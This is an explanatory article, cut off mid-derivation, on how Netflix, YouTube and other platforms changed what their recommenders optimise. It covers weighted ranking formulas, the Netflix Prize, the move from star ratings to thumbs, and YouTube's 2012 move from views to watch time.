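# How Netflix, YouTube and Facebook Changed What Their Recommendations Optimise: Ratings, Clicks, Watch Time and Surveys

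## What does a recommender optimise, and what can it observe about satisfaction?

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a collection too large for anyone to look through and ranks them for a particular person. The items may be films on Netflix, videos on YouTube or posts on Facebook. Engineers build each system to increase a quantity called its objective, such as the expected number of minutes watched. Nobody can directly measure how much good a film or post did the person who saw it, so companies use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for that benefit.

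Netflix, YouTube and Facebook have all changed the proxies their recommenders optimise. Netflix moved from star ratings to thumbs and viewing data. YouTube moved from clicks to watch time (the minutes a viewer spends watching a video) and later added surveys. In 2018, Facebook adopted a formula that favoured exchanges between people who know each other. Judging whether any of these changes brought recommendations closer to what people value requires knowing where a proxy fits into a recommender and how much of a person's satisfaction it can capture.

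### From predictions to an ordered list

In August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published the code behind its main feed, including the parameters that weight different signals, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the published code, but the company has disclosed far more than most platforms do.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a personal walk-through of that code, describes the steps in order. When someone opens the app, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. For each candidate, a statistical model estimates how likely the person is to take each of about sixty actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, copying its link, muting its author or reporting it. The software multiplies each estimate by the weight for that action and adds up the results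 to get the post's score. After some adjustments (a second post by the same author loses part of its score, for instance), it sorts the candidates by score and shows the top few dozen.

A model of this kind learns from the platform's own records. Each showing of a post to a person provides one example, which pairs the data the platform had about the person and the post with what the person did next. Training adjusts the model until its estimates fit the records, so that among a hundred showings with an estimated 8% chance of a reply, about eight get one. Engineers can train a model this way to predict anything the platform logs, but not regret that leaves no trace in the log.

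The multiplying and adding is the ranking formula. In *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023), a technical paper on how to set it, the score of an item for a user has this general form:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action on this item, and each w is the weight on that action. For a continuous quantity such as watch time, p is an expected number of minutes instead. The model produces the p's, which differ for every pairing of user and item, while someone at the company chose the w's.

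*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays Business Insider's account of X's weights in August 2026: 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, about 4 for a follow, about 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, and about 20 for copying the post's link. Each weight is multiplied by the probability that the user will take that action, not by the number of people who have already taken it, so one copied link does not add as much reach as forty likes. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the link adds 0.02. Rare actions therefore need large weights to affect the score much. Muting an author and marking a post "not interested" have negative weights.

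Suppose a friend's photograph of a dog and a stranger's provocative claim about politics compete for the top of one person's feed. This example includes only likes and replies. The probabilities are invented, but the starting weights are X's from August 2026.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 30% | 1% | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16 |
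| Political claim | 6% | 8% | 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.43 | 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11 |

With a reply weight of 5, the political claim scores more than twice as high as the dog, but with a weight of 1 the dog ranks first. The order flips at a weight of about 1.7, where 0.15 + 0.01w equals 0.03 + 0.08w. The two columns use the same person, posts and predictions and differ only in the reply weight, which is one number in a configuration file.

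Companies often change these weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted about the formula Twitter released in 2023. X's August figures are already out of date. Mick's thread on the company's code releases, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, put the weight on a like at 0.708 by early December 2026.

X is broadly typical, though. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven major platforms. It reports that most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, meaning any action a user takes on an item, including clicking, watching, liking, commenting and sharing. The core is usually a weighted sum like the one above, though the full system often has hundreds more terms and exceptions.

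### What a platform can record

Explicit feedback is what users say about an item through star ratings, thumbs or survey answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the platform records without asking, such as clicks, plays and minutes watched. It takes users no effort to give, so a platform collects it from everybody, including the many people who never rate anything. But it is ambiguous, since someone who played forty minutes of a documentary may have been absorbed or asleep.

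A like has features of both engagement and deliberate feedback. People press the button on purpose to express something, but Cunningham and colleagues count it as engagement, partly because other users can see it. A like can also be a courtesy to a friend, and even a sincere one can leave unclear what the person liked. In their example, someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys might like the awards, the artist or the dress.

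Companies can get round some of this with an item survey, which asks a sample of users about one particular video or post, such as whether it was worth their time. The platform picks the sample at random, which matters because a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the likes and comments. But surveys cover only a small part of what people watch, so companies train a model on the answers to estimate how users would have answered surveys they never saw. Each of these predicted survey answers can enter the ranking formula as another p with its own weight.

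Users can also tell a recommender directly what they want, by following or blocking an account or asking to see less of something. *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a policy paper from the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University, treats these controls as the most robust evidence of what users want in the long run, where that evidence exists. But it acknowledges that only a fraction of people ever use them.

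Retention is whether users return to a service, or keep their subscription, over a stated period. Companies often track it by counting daily or monthly active users. It is hard to use in a formula that scores one item at a time, because whether someone comes back next month depends on hundreds of items together, and on much else besides. There is no obvious way to tell how much the dog photograph helped or hurt. Companies mostly use retention to judge whole versions of the product.

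### Four things "maximise" can mean

They make those judgements with experiments. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users one of two versions and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, any sizeable difference between large groups must come from the version. Most such tests are short, so to measure long-run effects a company keeps a holdout group of users on the old version for months. A change that tricks people into clicking may look good after a week but bad after half a year, once those who felt tricked have left.

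If a new formula leads publishers to write differently, a comparison with the holdout group won't measure that part of the effect, because people in the holdout group read the changed articles too.

"The platform maximises engagement" can accordingly be a claim about a company's ambitions or about a line of its code. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels:

| Level | What it governs | Typical measures |
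|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What the firm, or a team within it, aims for overall | Daily active users, revenue, the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Long-run team goal | Whether a team's work over 6 to 12 months made a difference, compared with a holdout group | Change in views, daily active users and quality |
| Launch test | Whether to release a new feature, after an A/B test of one or two weeks | Change in clicks, views and quality |
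| Ranking weight | Which item this user sees first | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

("Quality" is a score for the item itself, whoever is looking at it, such as a rating for spam or toxicity.)

Satisfaction gets harder to use further down this table. A company can adopt it as a goal simply by saying so. A team can aim at it only if survey answers differ measurably between the holdout group and everyone else, and a launch test needs that difference to show within two weeks. By the usual rule of thumb, reliably detecting a difference of d standard deviations takes about 16/d² answers in each group. For a shift of one hundredth of a standard deviation, that is 160,000 completed surveys per group, and the workshop participants agreed that most ranking changes move satisfaction too little to detect reliably. A test collects enormous numbers of clicks on its first day, so launch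 decisions tend to rely on clicks even where executives sincerely care about something else. Incentives reinforce this tendency. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage.

A ranking formula can include satisfaction only as a predicted survey answer. Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance that the user in the earlier example would call the dog photograph worth their time, and a 30% chance for the political claim. If a reply keeps its original weight of 5 and the company gives the survey prediction a weight of 0.1, the photograph scores 0.27 and the claim 0.46. The company can truthfully say that it asks people what they find worthwhile and uses their answers to rank posts, but the political claim still ranks first until the survey weight passes roughly 0.58.

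A promise to optimise for satisfaction means little unless we know the level at which it applies and, if it applies to the formula, how satisfaction's weight compares with the others. A term's influence depends on both its weight and how much its predictions vary from item to item. In the example, replies put the political claim ahead by 0.35, while likes put the dog ahead by 0.12 and survey answers put it ahead by only 0.04.

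A company acting in good faith would still have trouble finding the right weights to make its formula serve a long-run goal, and Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to do it. Experiments have to be so large and so long that a company can try only a few of the possible combinations of weights. Past data are plentiful, but users who reply a lot differ from users who don't in many ways besides what the feed showed them, and analysts struggle to adjust for those differences.

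### Three readings of "lasting satisfaction"

Even a company that put satisfaction first at every level would have to define it. Lasting satisfaction could mean that people endorse the time they spent when they look back on it, that they keep coming back, or that their lives go better.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute takes the endorsement view. It defines long-term value by people's deliberative, forward-looking preferences, and it treats regret or a reported loss of self-control among meaningful numbers of users as a sign that a design has failed. But judgments made in hindsight can also be distorted. Someone may say they regret an evening of silly videos because it is embarrassing to admit to, even though they were tired and the videos were what they needed.

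Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the workshop paper, makes the case for counting return visits in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*. He argues that a person who returns to a product over months or years is probably getting something out of it, and that people spend more of their time on things that matter to them. That seems right as a general tendency, but it is weaker for any one person, who may return out of habit or because all their friends are there. Leaving can also be a sign of success, as when two people meet on a dating site and no longer need it.

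People can endorse what they watch and still be wrong about whether it makes their lives better. A viewer might return daily to a channel of confident medical advice, endorse every hour of it, and be in worse health as a result. Endorsement is closer than return visits or actual benefit to the ordinary meaning of "lasting satisfaction", so the unqualified term is best kept for value that a person still affirms later, as distinct from a momentary wish to click or keep watching.

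A platform can observe whether each user returns simply by running the service. It can learn whether people endorse what it recommends only from those who answer a question, and how their lives are going only from occasional well-being surveys, in which the app is one of many influences. For everyone else it needs proxies, some closer to lasting satisfaction than others. A click reflects momentary curiosity. An item survey records an opinion, but usually one formed soon after watching rather than a month later, so even a survey answer is a proxy for lasting satisfaction, and a predicted survey answer is one step further from it.

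Recommenders are therefore a very large real-world example of machines that infer what people want from partial evidence and act on what they infer. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act on human values and intentions, have begun to study feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model labels the values that posts express, and the algorithm ranks the posts using weights for how much to amplify or dampen each value.

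## Why did Netflix replace star ratings with thumbs and viewing data?

Netflix began as a DVD rental service by post. Members kept an online queue of films, and the company mailed them the next disc when they returned the last one. Netflix could see what members ordered, but a disc might then sit unwatched for a month. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), a technical account by two people at the company, says a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched a film.

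askgib, in *A Brief History of Netflix Personalization (Part One, from 1998 to 2006)*, dates the five-star scale to 2001. The stars did two jobs. Members clicked them to rate a film they had seen, and Netflix also used them to display how much it expected a member to like a film they hadn't. At times it stacked several rows of stars together, for the expected rating, the average rating and the ratings of friends, which askgib calls a mess.

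Recommending films therefore seemed to depend on predicting star ratings. If Netflix could predict that a member would give *Casablanca* five stars, it could suggest the film. A program called Cinematch made these predictions, but some of its suggestions seemed close to random. Reed Hastings, then the chief executive, spent the 2005 Christmas holiday trying to improve Cinematch with spreadsheets and concluded that the problem was beyond him, according to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010), a memoir of the contest that followed.

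### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its members' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Contestants could download more than 100 million ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films and series over seven years. Each record held an anonymous customer number, a title, a date and a number of stars. Netflix withheld the stars for another 2.8 million records. Teams could upload their predictions for these at most once a day, and a server scored them.

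The score was the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (predicted stars − actual stars)² ]

Here n is the number of ratings and Σ means adding up all the squared errors. Suppose a program predicts 4, 3, 5 and 2 stars for four films and the customer gives them 5, 3, 3 and 2. The errors are 1, 0, 2 and 0 stars, and their squares are 1, 0, 4 and 0. The squares average 1.25, and the square root of that is about 1.12. A plain average of the errors would be 0.75. The two-star error accounts for four fifths of the squared total, so reducing a large error lowers RMSE more than reducing a small one by the same amount.

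Predicting each film's average rating for every user gives an RMSE of about 1.05. Cinematch scored 0.9525, which put the target at 0.8572. In September 2009, Netflix gave the prize to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, for a score of 0.8567. A rival merger had matched that score but submitted twenty minutes later. More than 5,000 teams had spent nearly three years reducing the typical error by about a tenth of a star. A gain that small can still change which ten films rank highest for a given person.

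The most successful single technique was matrix factorization. It gives every film and every customer a list of numbers, multiplies each of the film's numbers by the matching number for the customer, and adds up the results to get a predicted rating. The numbers come from training on known ratings. Nobody decides in advance what they stand for, though some turn out to have a recognizable meaning. Sill found one number that was highest for the *American Pie* films and lowest for classics such as *Citizen Kane*.

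Netflix did use some of this work, according to *Netflix Recommendations* (Amatriain and Basilico, 2012), a post by two of its engineers. The leading team after the first year had spent more than 2,000 hours on a blend of 107 algorithms that improved on Cinematch by 8.43%. Netflix took the two best algorithms, matrix factorization and the restricted Boltzmann machine (a kind of neural network). Their prediction errors were 0.8914 and 0.8990 separately and 0.88 together. The engineers then had to adapt them to handle more than 5 billion ratings and to keep learning as new ones came in.

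Those two algorithms alone delivered roughly three quarters of the improvement that eventually won the million-dollar prize. The winning entry blended hundreds of models, and when Netflix tested some of the entry's new methods, the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. Netflix did not use the final blend, but in 2015 it was still predicting ratings with algorithms that had come out of the contest.

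People don't rate films consistently, which also limits how accurate any recommender can be. Amatriain, in *Big & Personal* (2013), writes that this limit was fairly close to the prize threshold. Some of the variation has nothing to do with the films. Sill describes a model that used only the day of the week. Ratings were lower on Mondays and higher at weekends, even after allowing for the kinds of film people rated on each day. The model predicted very poorly on its own, but it could improve a blend of models that had ignored weekdays.

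The contest's bigger limitation was that it tested only how well entrants could predict ratings. Every record in the data was a rating that someone had chosen to give, usually to a film they had also chosen to watch. Even a perfect entry would have shown Netflix only how people judge the films they pick, but by 2009 Netflix needed to know which film someone would pick on a given evening.

### What streaming changed

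Netflix launched its streaming service in 2007, a year into the contest. Amatriain and Basilico explain that streaming changed the recommendation problem as well as the data. DVD subscribers picked films to watch days later, and they chose carefully because exchanging a bad disc took more than a day. Streaming viewers wanted something to watch immediately, and could sample several films before settling on one, then watch more in the same session.

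Netflix could now see what each member played, whether they finished it, which device they used, and the time and day of the week. It also knew which recommendations it had shown them that they had not played. Star ratings had no real equivalent to this, because a film nobody rated might have been either unwanted or unnoticed.

In early 2012, members were giving about 4 million ratings a day. They had streamed 2 billion hours in the last quarter of 2011, or about 22 million hours a day, all of which Netflix recorded. That works out to roughly one rating for every five or six hours of viewing.

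The new customers were also impatient. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt cite consumer research suggesting that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, perhaps three of them in detail. A member who has found nothing appealing by then is substantially more likely to leave. A list of films the member would rate highly may be no use in that time. Amatriain and Basilico write that using predicted ratings alone can fill the list with obscure titles and leave out things the member would happily watch but not rate highly.

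Their remedy was to mix predicted ratings with popularity. Amatriain gives the simplest version:

score(u, v) = w₁p(v) + w₂r(u, v) + b

Here u is the member, v is the video, p is the video's popularity, r is the rating the system expects this member to give it, and b is a constant. In an example with invented numbers, a silent epic has an expected rating of 4.6 and a popularity of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a heist comedy has an expected rating of 3.6 and a popularity of 0.8. The epic ranks higher on expected rating alone. If popularity has a weight of 2 and expected rating a weight of 1, the comedy ranks higher, scoring 5.2 to the epic's 4.8 before b is added to both.

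This is a ranking formula like the one in X's feed, except that Netflix used a learning algorithm to set the weights instead of having someone pick them by hand. Netflix gave the algorithm positive and negative examples from past data, and it found the weights that best served the goal. A positive example was usually a play. With weights fitted this way, an expected star rating counts only as far as it helps to predict what people will play. The rating, which had been the objective, became one of many inputs in the full system, alongside searches, scrolling and time spent on a page.

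By 2015, Netflix was judging new algorithms by how much time members spent watching over two to six months and by how many cancelled. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that the days of stars and DVDs had "long passed". Netflix didn't replace stars with thumbs until 2017, well after it had stopped relying mainly on ratings, so the two decisions need separate explanations.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe several problems with viewing data. A film lasts perhaps 90 to 120 minutes, while a series might run to 60 hour-long episodes. Counting hours makes the series worth 30 to 40 films, which they think gives it far too much credit. Counting titles started makes it worth one film, which probably gives it too little. Many profiles also have several users, and small children like to watch the same thing again and again, which can badly distort their parents' recommendations.

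Abandoned plays are hard to interpret. To judge whether someone meant to return to a half-watched film, Netflix looked at how long ago they stopped, whether they stopped near the start or the end, and what they had watched since. But when a new algorithm changed the number of abandoned plays, the company could not tell whether the change was for the better, because an increase could come from worse suggestions or from people feeling free to try things.

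### The 2017 switch to thumbs

Netflix still asked for ratings and wanted more of them. In a 2016 test, it replaced the stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down for hundreds of thousands of members. Thumbs drew 200% more ratings, or three times as many. Todd Yellin, the vice president of product, gave these figures at a press briefing in March 2017, Variety reported. Netflix switched to thumbs that April.

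Netflix's announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, attributes the change to confusion about what the stars meant. On shopping and restaurant sites, stars show the average of everyone's reviews, and people add ratings to advise strangers. On Netflix, the stars beside a title predicted how much that particular member would like it, and rating films helped improve the member's suggestions. Many members did not realise this, but people seemed to understand thumbs as a way to teach the system their own taste.

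Netflix replaced the predicted stars with a percentage match, which estimated how well a title suited a member based on their viewing habits and behaviour. It showed no number for titles that scored below 50%. When a member gave a title a thumbs-down, Netflix immediately removed it from their homepage. Netflix kept the old star ratings (more than 10 billion at one point) and continued to use them for recommendations.

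The test shows that people press thumbs more readily than stars, but not whether Netflix learned more about their tastes. A thumbs rating has two possible answers, so it can carry at most one bit of information, the amount in an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A choice among five stars can carry at most log₂5, or about 2.3 bits, so three thumbs ratings can carry slightly more than one star rating. Real ratings carry less than these maximums, which assume that people use every answer equally often and choose the one they mean.

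The value of the extra ratings also depends on who gave them. A few ratings from people who had never rated anything would be much more informative than a few more from someone who had already rated 2,000 films. The announcement gives the increase in volume, but not how it was spread across users or whether the new ratings made recommendations more accurate.

Some of the increase could also be due to novelty. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt had warned two years earlier that existing members often react to a change itself, so Netflix preferred to test on new members. Testing lasted more than a year, so novelty is unlikely to explain all of the 200% increase.

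Intuitively, the confusion argument seems stronger to me than the volume argument alone, but both need a comparison that is missing. Netflix could have trained a separate model on each group's ratings and checked which better predicted something outside the training data, such as what members said a month later about the films they had watched.

### What people rate highly and what they watch

Yellin argued for using viewing data because members' ratings didn't match what they watched most. He said members would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watch silly films more often. Netflix had made ratings less important, he said, because "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important".

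One possible explanation for the mismatch is that a rating can combine how good people think a film is with how much they enjoyed it, while they choose what to watch mainly for enjoyment. A commenter under Variety's report described a bad film that was great fun, worth two stars for quality and five for enjoyment. On this view, the documentary's fifth star partly reflects respect, and Netflix was right to discount it.

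But the same behaviour has other explanations. Another commenter pointed out that Netflix's own scale defined three stars as "liked it" and five as "loved it", so a member who gives a comedy three stars and then watches several more comedies is being consistent. A third said they watched more three-star titles because so much of the catalogue was poor, and would have watched more five-star ones if there had been any. How often people watch a type of film depends on how much of it Netflix has and where it appears on the screen.

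Mood and effort also affect what people choose to watch. Someone may think a film about a famine is the best thing they have seen all year and still not want to watch another one after work. One Variety commenter would leave undemanding television on repeat in the background, but watch something good once, with full attention. Ranking programmes by hours viewed would put that person's background television above the programmes they thought were good.

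These explanations call for different responses from Netflix. If viewers gave documentaries five stars out of politeness, Netflix should show fewer of them. If viewers were tired, it should show comedies on weeknights and keep the documentaries for Sunday. If the catalogue had few good films, it should buy better ones. Yellin's comparison shows that ratings and viewing measure different things, but it fits all of these explanations, so it doesn't settle which measure is closer to what people value.

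Netflix has a good reason to use viewing data. It has to fill a screen with things a person might watch tonight, and past viewing predicts that better than ratings do. Intuition about what makes a good recommendation is also unreliable. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt show two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*, a political drama. One looks more relevant and includes the British original, while the other favours popular titles. The popular list did better in an A/B test. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also report that when members spend more time watching, fewer of them cancel, so viewing time is at least connected to whether people keep paying for Netflix.

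I find that convincing as an account of what works for Netflix.

Netflix's suggestions influenced about 80% of the hours people streamed in 2015, so past and future viewing resemble each other partly because the same system shaped both. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe this loop: Netflix recommends a video widely because people watch it, and people then watch it because Netflix recommends it. The resemblance does not establish that recommendations based on viewing leave people better off, or even more satisfied.

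The comparison also favours viewing data because past plays have an obvious advantage over opinions when the test is how well a signal predicts future plays. Amatriain and Basilico set a broader goal, to rank highest the titles that a member is most likely to "play and enjoy", but Netflix can directly observe only the playing. Checking Yellin's conclusion against lasting satisfaction would require asking members a week or a month later which evenings they were glad to have spent watching. Netflix has since built proxy rewards and an internal quality metric to estimate satisfaction better than viewing hours alone can.

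### Two thumbs up, and the buttons in 2026

Under the thumbs system, members gave the same thumbs-up to a film they quite enjoyed and one they urged all their friends to watch. Netflix later acknowledged this limitation, and in April 2022 it added a third button, two thumbs up. *Netflix adds Double Thumbs Up recommendations* (Roseveare, 2022) quotes Christine Doig-Cardet, Netflix's director of product innovation, as saying that members' feelings "can go beyond a simple like or dislike". According to an Adweek round-up, Netflix had begun work on the button about a year and a half earlier, after members raised the issue in surveys and interviews.

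This lets members show again whether they liked or loved a title, as they could with stars, but they still can't distinguish mild dislike from loathing. Leaving out a second dislike button is reasonable, since either kind of dislike is enough reason to stop recommending the title.

Netflix still offers the three choices in 2026, with clearer labels. Its help page *How to rate TV shows and movies* lists them as "Not for me", "I like this" and "Love this!". All three describe the viewer's reaction rather than grade the film, which removes some of the old confusion between quality and enjoyment. The percentage match no longer appears on the page, and a good match may now carry a double-thumbs icon instead. Titles with the most positive ratings also get a public "Most Liked" label.

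Netflix still relies heavily on viewing data. In its explanation of the recommender, Netflix says that the signals that update its algorithms include what members start, whether they finish it and how they rate it, and that recent activity outweighs older activity. The explanation begins with the likelihood that a member will enjoy a title and ends with predicting what they are "most likely to watch", the same two things that Yellin described as mismatched.

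*Netflix Adds AI Recommendation Option to TV App* (Cobb, 2026) describes AI Discover, a tab that Netflix announced in November 2026 and will give to a small group of members first. The tab asks members to pick a theme, such as "Scare Me", "Family Movie Night" or "Quick Watches", and then suggests matching titles. A "Tune Your Recommendations" button beside each title lets them keep it or tell Netflix not to suggest it again. Stars and thumbs collect an opinion about a title, usually after the member has seen it. A choice of theme is explicit feedback about what the member wants that evening, which Netflix otherwise has to guess from clues such as the time of day and the device.

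## Why did YouTube move from clicks to watch time?

Netflix chooses what goes into its catalogue, but anyone can upload a video to YouTube. Uploaders write their own titles and pick the thumbnails, the still images that viewers see before they click. Someone who earns advertising money from views has a reason to pick a thumbnail that makes the video look better than it is. In 2011, YouTube realised that its new recommender was helping uploaders who did this.

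### What the view count hid

In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), a post on YouTube's blog, Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, recalls that the site's first recommendation system, in 2008, ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page. Few people watched those videos, and most viewing began with a search or a link on another site.

By 2011, when Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations, YouTube had a machine-learning system that optimised for the number of video views. Views went up a lot, and the team was happy. Then it looked at sessions, the records of what one person did in a single visit. Some of the sessions with more views "seemed to be the worst experiences for the viewers", Goodrow told Shubhi Tandon of the magazine Businessworld.

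His 2021 post gives an example of the fault. Someone searches for highlights of that year's Wimbledon match and clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest footage of it, but the video shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The viewer tries a recommendation from the Up Next panel, which is another fan talking, and goes through several more of these videos before reaching the tennis.

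If the viewer opens four videos of people talking before finding the match, YouTube records five views, but it records only one if the match is the first result. A system that maximises views will therefore tend to rank misleading videos above the ones people are looking for, even though nobody at the company wants that. Goodrow compared the system to a rocket booster because it makes a product go faster in whatever direction the product is pointing.

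Some uploaders exploited this. The "Reply Girls" copied the tags of popular videos so that their own videos would appear alongside them, and used thumbnails showing cleavage to attract clicks. Soon after YouTube changed its system, Goodrow said in a radio interview with WNYC Studios that the change was broader than a response to them and that his team had been working on it since the year before.

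### The 2012 change

In September 2011, Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to propose a new goal: "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time". Goodrow took six months to persuade them. The email appears in *Measure What Matters*, a book on corporate goal-setting by the investor John Doerr. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, an essay critical of the result of the change, retells Doerr's account.

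On March 15, 2012, YouTube began choosing suggested videos by watch time instead of views. Views fell by about 20% in a day. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, uploaders phoned to say that something had broken. One had quit a job to make videos, which Goodrow described as misleading, and could no longer pay the mortgage. Goodrow alternated between pride and panic until he saw from the data that as many people were visiting as before.

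YouTube extended the change to search in October 2012. Whiteside (2012) reported it on October 14 in *YouTubes' search is now ranking videos by 'minutes watched'*. In its announcement, YouTube summed up the experimental results as "less clicking, more watching".

People did spend longer on each video. Softpedia (2012) put the average at 2.96 minutes in March 2011, 3.39 in January 2012 and 3.95 by mid-May. Business Insider, citing AdWeek, reported a rise from one minute to four over roughly the same period. The Softpedia figures are more believable. They show an increase of about one minute, which someone may have misread as an increase from one minute.

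Accounts of total watch time in those first months conflict. YouTube told creators that it increased immediately, while Softpedia reported that it had fallen along with views. Softpedia seems to have inferred this rather than measured it, but the inference is plausible. Minutes per video rose by about 17% between January and May. If views were 20% lower, total watch time would be 0.80 × 1.17, or about 94% of its earlier level. The average would have had to reach 4.24 minutes for total watch time to stay level. This calculation is only a rough check, because the 20% fall describes one day in March and the averages come from other months. Total watch time had probably grown by about a third from a year earlier, since Softpedia says views in May 2012 were about the same as the year before, and people were watching about a third longer per view.

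Business Insider reported in 2015 that YouTube's watch time had risen by 50% a year since the change, and Tandon's article gives 60% for the latest year. The number of daily viewers also rose by 40% over that year, so the average daily viewer was watching only about 14% more (1.6 / 1.4 ≈ 1.14), and most of the growth came from having more viewers. Goodrow gave some of the credit to the recommender and some to a redesigned homepage, and people were also watching twice as much on their phones. A holdout group could show how much of the increase was due to the recommender, but these figures cover the whole site.

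YouTube stopped publishing its total daily views after 2012. The press later compared YouTube with Facebook by views, which frustrated Goodrow because Facebook counted a view after three seconds. Views still matter to creators, though. When YouTube announced in 2026 that it would change how it counts them, creators worried about a flood of "AI slop", or low-quality AI-generated videos, according to *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* (Mendez, 2026).

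### Viewers, television and advertising

YouTube gave most of its reasons for preferring watch time in a 2012 post for creators, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. If people watch more, YouTube wrote, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". Goodrow made the same argument to Tandon, saying that people's time is precious, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, they must be getting more value from it.

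The post also compares YouTube with television. People were watching over 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day, and YouTube wanted to become more important in people's lives. Longer viewing would also bring more revenue for the creators who shared in YouTube's advertising income. YouTube would benefit too, as Business Insider explained, because the longer someone watches a video, the more likely YouTube can insert an advertisement, and more time on the site means more advertisements overall. Doerr calls this a "virtuous cycle", in which satisfied viewers bring in advertising and advertising brings in creators.

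In the Wimbledon example, all of these reasons favour the same change. The viewer gets the tennis sooner, watches more of it, and sees more advertisements. But suppose someone wants to unblock a sink, finds a clear two-minute video, and closes the app. The visit served that person very well, but it did little to help YouTube compete with television or sell advertising. A ten-minute video with the same instructions at minute seven would have helped more with both. YouTube's reasons for the change don't establish whether the viewer's interest or the company's should come first in such a case, and a system that maximises minutes will recommend the longer video.

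On the radio, Goodrow compared the old system to a camera shop whose staff recommend whichever camera most people buy. He said it would be better if customers came back and told the shop how much they liked the camera. That is a good argument against counting clicks, but watch time is more like recording how many hours each customer uses the camera than hearing how much they like it. Heavy use usually means that people like the camera, but it could also mean that slow menus make it take longer to use.

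### A billion hours a day

In autumn 2012, YouTube's leaders made watch time a company-wide target. They wanted people to be watching a billion hours a day by the end of 2016, about ten times as much as in 2012 and equal to about 20% of all the time people spent watching television. According to The Information, employees were told that the target would matter more than any other metric, including revenue. Doerr described the goal as "not revenues, not ads" in an interview on a podcast from ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange.

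YouTube divided its target of a billion hours of viewing a day among its teams, with separate goals for search and the main app, for living-room devices, and for gaming. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, later recalled people's fears that so much video "would break the internet", MediaPost reports. The Next Web's *YouTube says people now watch 1 billion hours of video* (2017) puts daily viewing at 300 million hours in late 2014, about a third of the target, and 500 million in 2015. YouTube reached a billion in October 2016, more than two months early.

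Much of the final gain in watch time came from very small improvements. Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, a summary of Doerr's account, says the team made about 150 changes in 2016 that each raised watch time by 0.2%, which compounds to about 35%. The team sometimes made decisions that reduced watch time in the short term, but it always calculated the loss first.

Watch time came close to being YouTube's measure at all four levels that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish: the company's goal, the teams' goal, the test for a proposed change and, as YouTube's engineers explained in 2016, the basis of the ranking itself. Fortune (2019) reported that such metrics also influenced how YouTube paid its staff. This reliance on watch time made the company very effective at finding improvements of 0.2%, but if minutes were a poor guide to what viewers valued, YouTube was unlikely to learn this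 from any other measure.

Announcing the milestone in *You know what's cool?*, Goodrow (2017) wrote that the billion hours "represents the enjoyment" of the videos people had made. But YouTube had only inferred that enjoyment from the hours watched. In 2011 it had been just as pleased with its rising view count, until engineers looked at what happened in viewing sessions. A system built to raise a metric will usually raise it, so the increase is weak evidence that YouTube chose the right metric.

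### How to turn a click predictor into a watch-time predictor

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube was estimating watch time by then. One neural network reduced millions of videos to a few hundred, based mainly on what the person had watched and searched for, and a second network ranked those.

The second network learned from impressions. An impression is one showing of a video's thumbnail and title to one person, who either clicks or doesn't. The network used hundreds of facts about the person and the video, such as how many videos the person had watched from the same channel. If someone had recently ignored a recommended video, its score dropped the next time the page loaded.

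Ordinary logistic regression would use these facts to estimate p, the probability of a click. The model combines them into a single number, z, and converts it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The odds of a click are the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click, or p/(1 − p). With this formula, the odds equal eᶻ. If N similar impressions get k clicks, training pushes the odds towards k/(N − k), the ratio of clicked to unclicked impressions.

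YouTube changed how much each example counts. An impression without a click still counts once, but a click counts in proportion to the minutes the person then watched. A click followed by six minutes of viewing counts as six clicks, and a click followed by thirty seconds counts as half of one. Training looks for the p that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ Tᵢ log p + (N − k) log(1 − p)

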